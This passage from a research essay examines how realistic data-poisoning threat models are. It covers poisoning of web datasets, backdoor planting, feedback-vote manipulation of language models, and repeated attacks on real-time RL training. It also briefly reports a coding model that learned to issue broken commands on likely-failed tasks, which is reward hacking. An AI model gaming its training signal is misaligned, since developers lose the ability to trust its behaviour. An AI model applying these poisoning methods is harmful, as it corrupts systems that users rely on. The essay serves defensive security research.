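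We don't know how many places a determined attacker could win in such a network. *SENTINEL* (2026) proposes a defence for a related arrangement, where different workers hold different layers of the model and a malicious one can corrupt the values it passes on. It assumes that 25% to 37.5% of workers are malicious. It addresses whether this is realistic by listing percentages from earlier papers and noting that detection is nearly perfect when fewer workers are malicious, but neither point is evidence about who joins real networks.

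### Web pages collected for pretraining

Developers usually collect pretraining data before training starts, so an attacker has to act before there is a model to respond to. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to ensure that poisoned data end up in the collection.

The first, split-view poisoning, exploits image datasets that consist only of web addresses and captions. Users download the images themselves, and some addresses belong to domains whose registration has lapsed. An attacker can buy these domains and serve different images from the ones the dataset's makers saw, but can't change the captions. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, would have cost at most $60 a year. In a simulated attack, 1,000 poisoned images (0.00025% of the dataset) made a model misclassify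 a chosen image 60% of the time.

The attacker can change what its domains serve at any time, but each change affects only later downloads. Once a developer has a copy, the attacker can't revise that copy in response to training.

The second method, frontrunning, exploits the snapshots Wikipedia publishes of its articles. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit stays in the snapshot if it was online when the snapshot program reached the article. English Wikipedia takes two snapshots a month and processes the articles in a predictable order. In most cases, Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about 30 minutes when the program would reach an article. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles, not accounting for bans and limits on editing, and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. The attacker needs precise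 timing only to get the edit online before the program reaches the article, and learns nothing about the model.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the domain attack on the two datasets they checked. After they warned the maintainers, those of six datasets added hashes (short codes that reveal any change to an image), and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. Yet three large datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Strict checking also discards a lot of good data. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

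Research since then suggests that small amounts of poison are more dangerous in integrity attacks than they had seemed. Souly and colleagues, for example, planted backdoors with 250 documents. But this research has not changed how often an attacker can act. An attacker could study a released model and post new pages before the developer next collects data, but would then respond only once per model rather than at every training step.

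### Votes and conversations

The closest real counterpart to a data poisoner who recomputes is a user of a service that learns from feedback, because the user can try each new version before giving more feedback. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied a user who controls only prompts and up or down votes. The developer trains on the model's own responses, so this user can't write a false statement into the training data directly. Instead, the user prompts the model to flip a coin and give either a true answer or a false one, then upvotes the false answers and downvotes the true ones.

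In a simulation with a 7-billion-parameter model, 200 of 2,000 rated responses came from the attacker. The model was tested on multiple-choice questions about invented subjects, such as an imaginary animal. It chose the false answer 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the question itself to the prompt. An attacker who could write the training responses raised the rate to 97%, so restricting what the attacker may send reduced the damage here too.

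The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. False facts had no effect at this amount of feedback, and they appeared in only 16% of answers even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of solutions. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap with poisoned preference data. The models learned to rank the attacker's response higher in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.

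Hillel and colleagues trained on one prepared set of feedback, so they tested a one-shot attack. Some services update often enough for a user to attack repeatedly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding model that learned from users' reactions and was updated as often as every five hours. Cursor, the company behind it, needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of its code-completion model and collect data for the next training step. Users could therefore see that model's behaviour between training steps.

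In five hours, an attacker could learn a good deal about the current version. With 400 responses to one prompt, it could estimate, to within about five percentage points, how often the model gives the wanted answer. Without the weights, the attacker could not compute the model's gradients, so it would need a substitute model to use the gradient inversion applied to CIFAR-10.

A cruder kind of recomputing could still help. Suppose the model gives the wanted answer with probability $q$, and the attacker votes it up each time. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each vote raises the answer's log-odds in proportion to $1-q$, so the average effect per prompt is proportional to

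$$q(1-q).$$

This is largest at $q=0.5$, which is why a coin flip makes a good prompt. At $q=0.9$ it is only 36% as large. A fixed prompt therefore becomes less effective as the attack succeeds, but an attacker who checks each version could reword the prompt to bring $q$ back towards 0.5. None of these studies tested such an attacker.

An attacker would probably contribute only a small share of the training data in a popular service. Each update of the coding model used billions of tokens, so someone who generated a million would supply at most 0.1%. Jackson and colleagues also tested every version before release, which should catch a general loss of quality more reliably than one narrow error. But their feedback system had gaps. At one point the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the developers discarded examples with broken commands instead of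 penalising them. An attacker could look for similar gaps.

### Should defenders plan for the worst case?

Bose and colleagues concede that an attacker who watches the entire training process "may seem unrealistic". They keep the assumption because outsiders can sometimes infer a model's hidden parameters from its answers, and because they want a bound that covers every attacker. Such a bound holds even if the developer misjudges who the attackers are or what they know. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that worst-case studies have led researchers to conclusions that don't apply to production systems.

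The two sides are partly discussing different inferences, one from worst-case guarantees and the other from worst-case attacks. A worst-case guarantee also holds in real systems that meet its other assumptions, but a successful worst-case attack may not work there, because a real attacker may lack the power it requires.

Worst-case tests can also show that a defense is less secure than it seemed, as Khan and colleagues' targeted attack on FLDetector did. Estimates of what is realistic can go out of date. A 0.01% limit based on the cost of breaking into phones, for example, does not apply to a network that anyone may join.

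But defending against attackers who don't exist can reduce accuracy and add computation. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 simulation with no attack, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for the plain average. Krum would therefore lower accuracy by about 40 points to prevent an attack that they estimate would lower it by about four. Krum also compares every pair of updates, which for 6,500 phones means about 21 million comparisons per round. Norm-bounding reached the same 86.6% as the average.

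A survey of practitioners supports each side in part. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) found that organisations often restrict access to their models and training data, so many research papers assume too much access. It also found that all six of the attack settings it examined can occur in practice. The choice of threat model therefore has to depend on the particular system, and its developer could collect most of the evidence needed:

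- **Visibility:** whether contributors receive weights, answers or nothing, and how many training steps pass between one look and the next.
- **Messages:** whether the learner computes the gradients itself, and whether the server or the contributor enforces any cap on their length.
- **Share:** how much of an update the largest group of accounts under common control has supplied, and what it costs to add another account.
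- **Value of reacting:** whether an attack that adapts to each version does more harm than its replay, the control described earlier.

The developer could measure the last of these with its own test accounts on a private copy. If the replay does as much harm as the live attack, hiding the weights or updating less often will not protect the system. The developer should then focus on limiting what each contributor can send and how many accounts one person can control.
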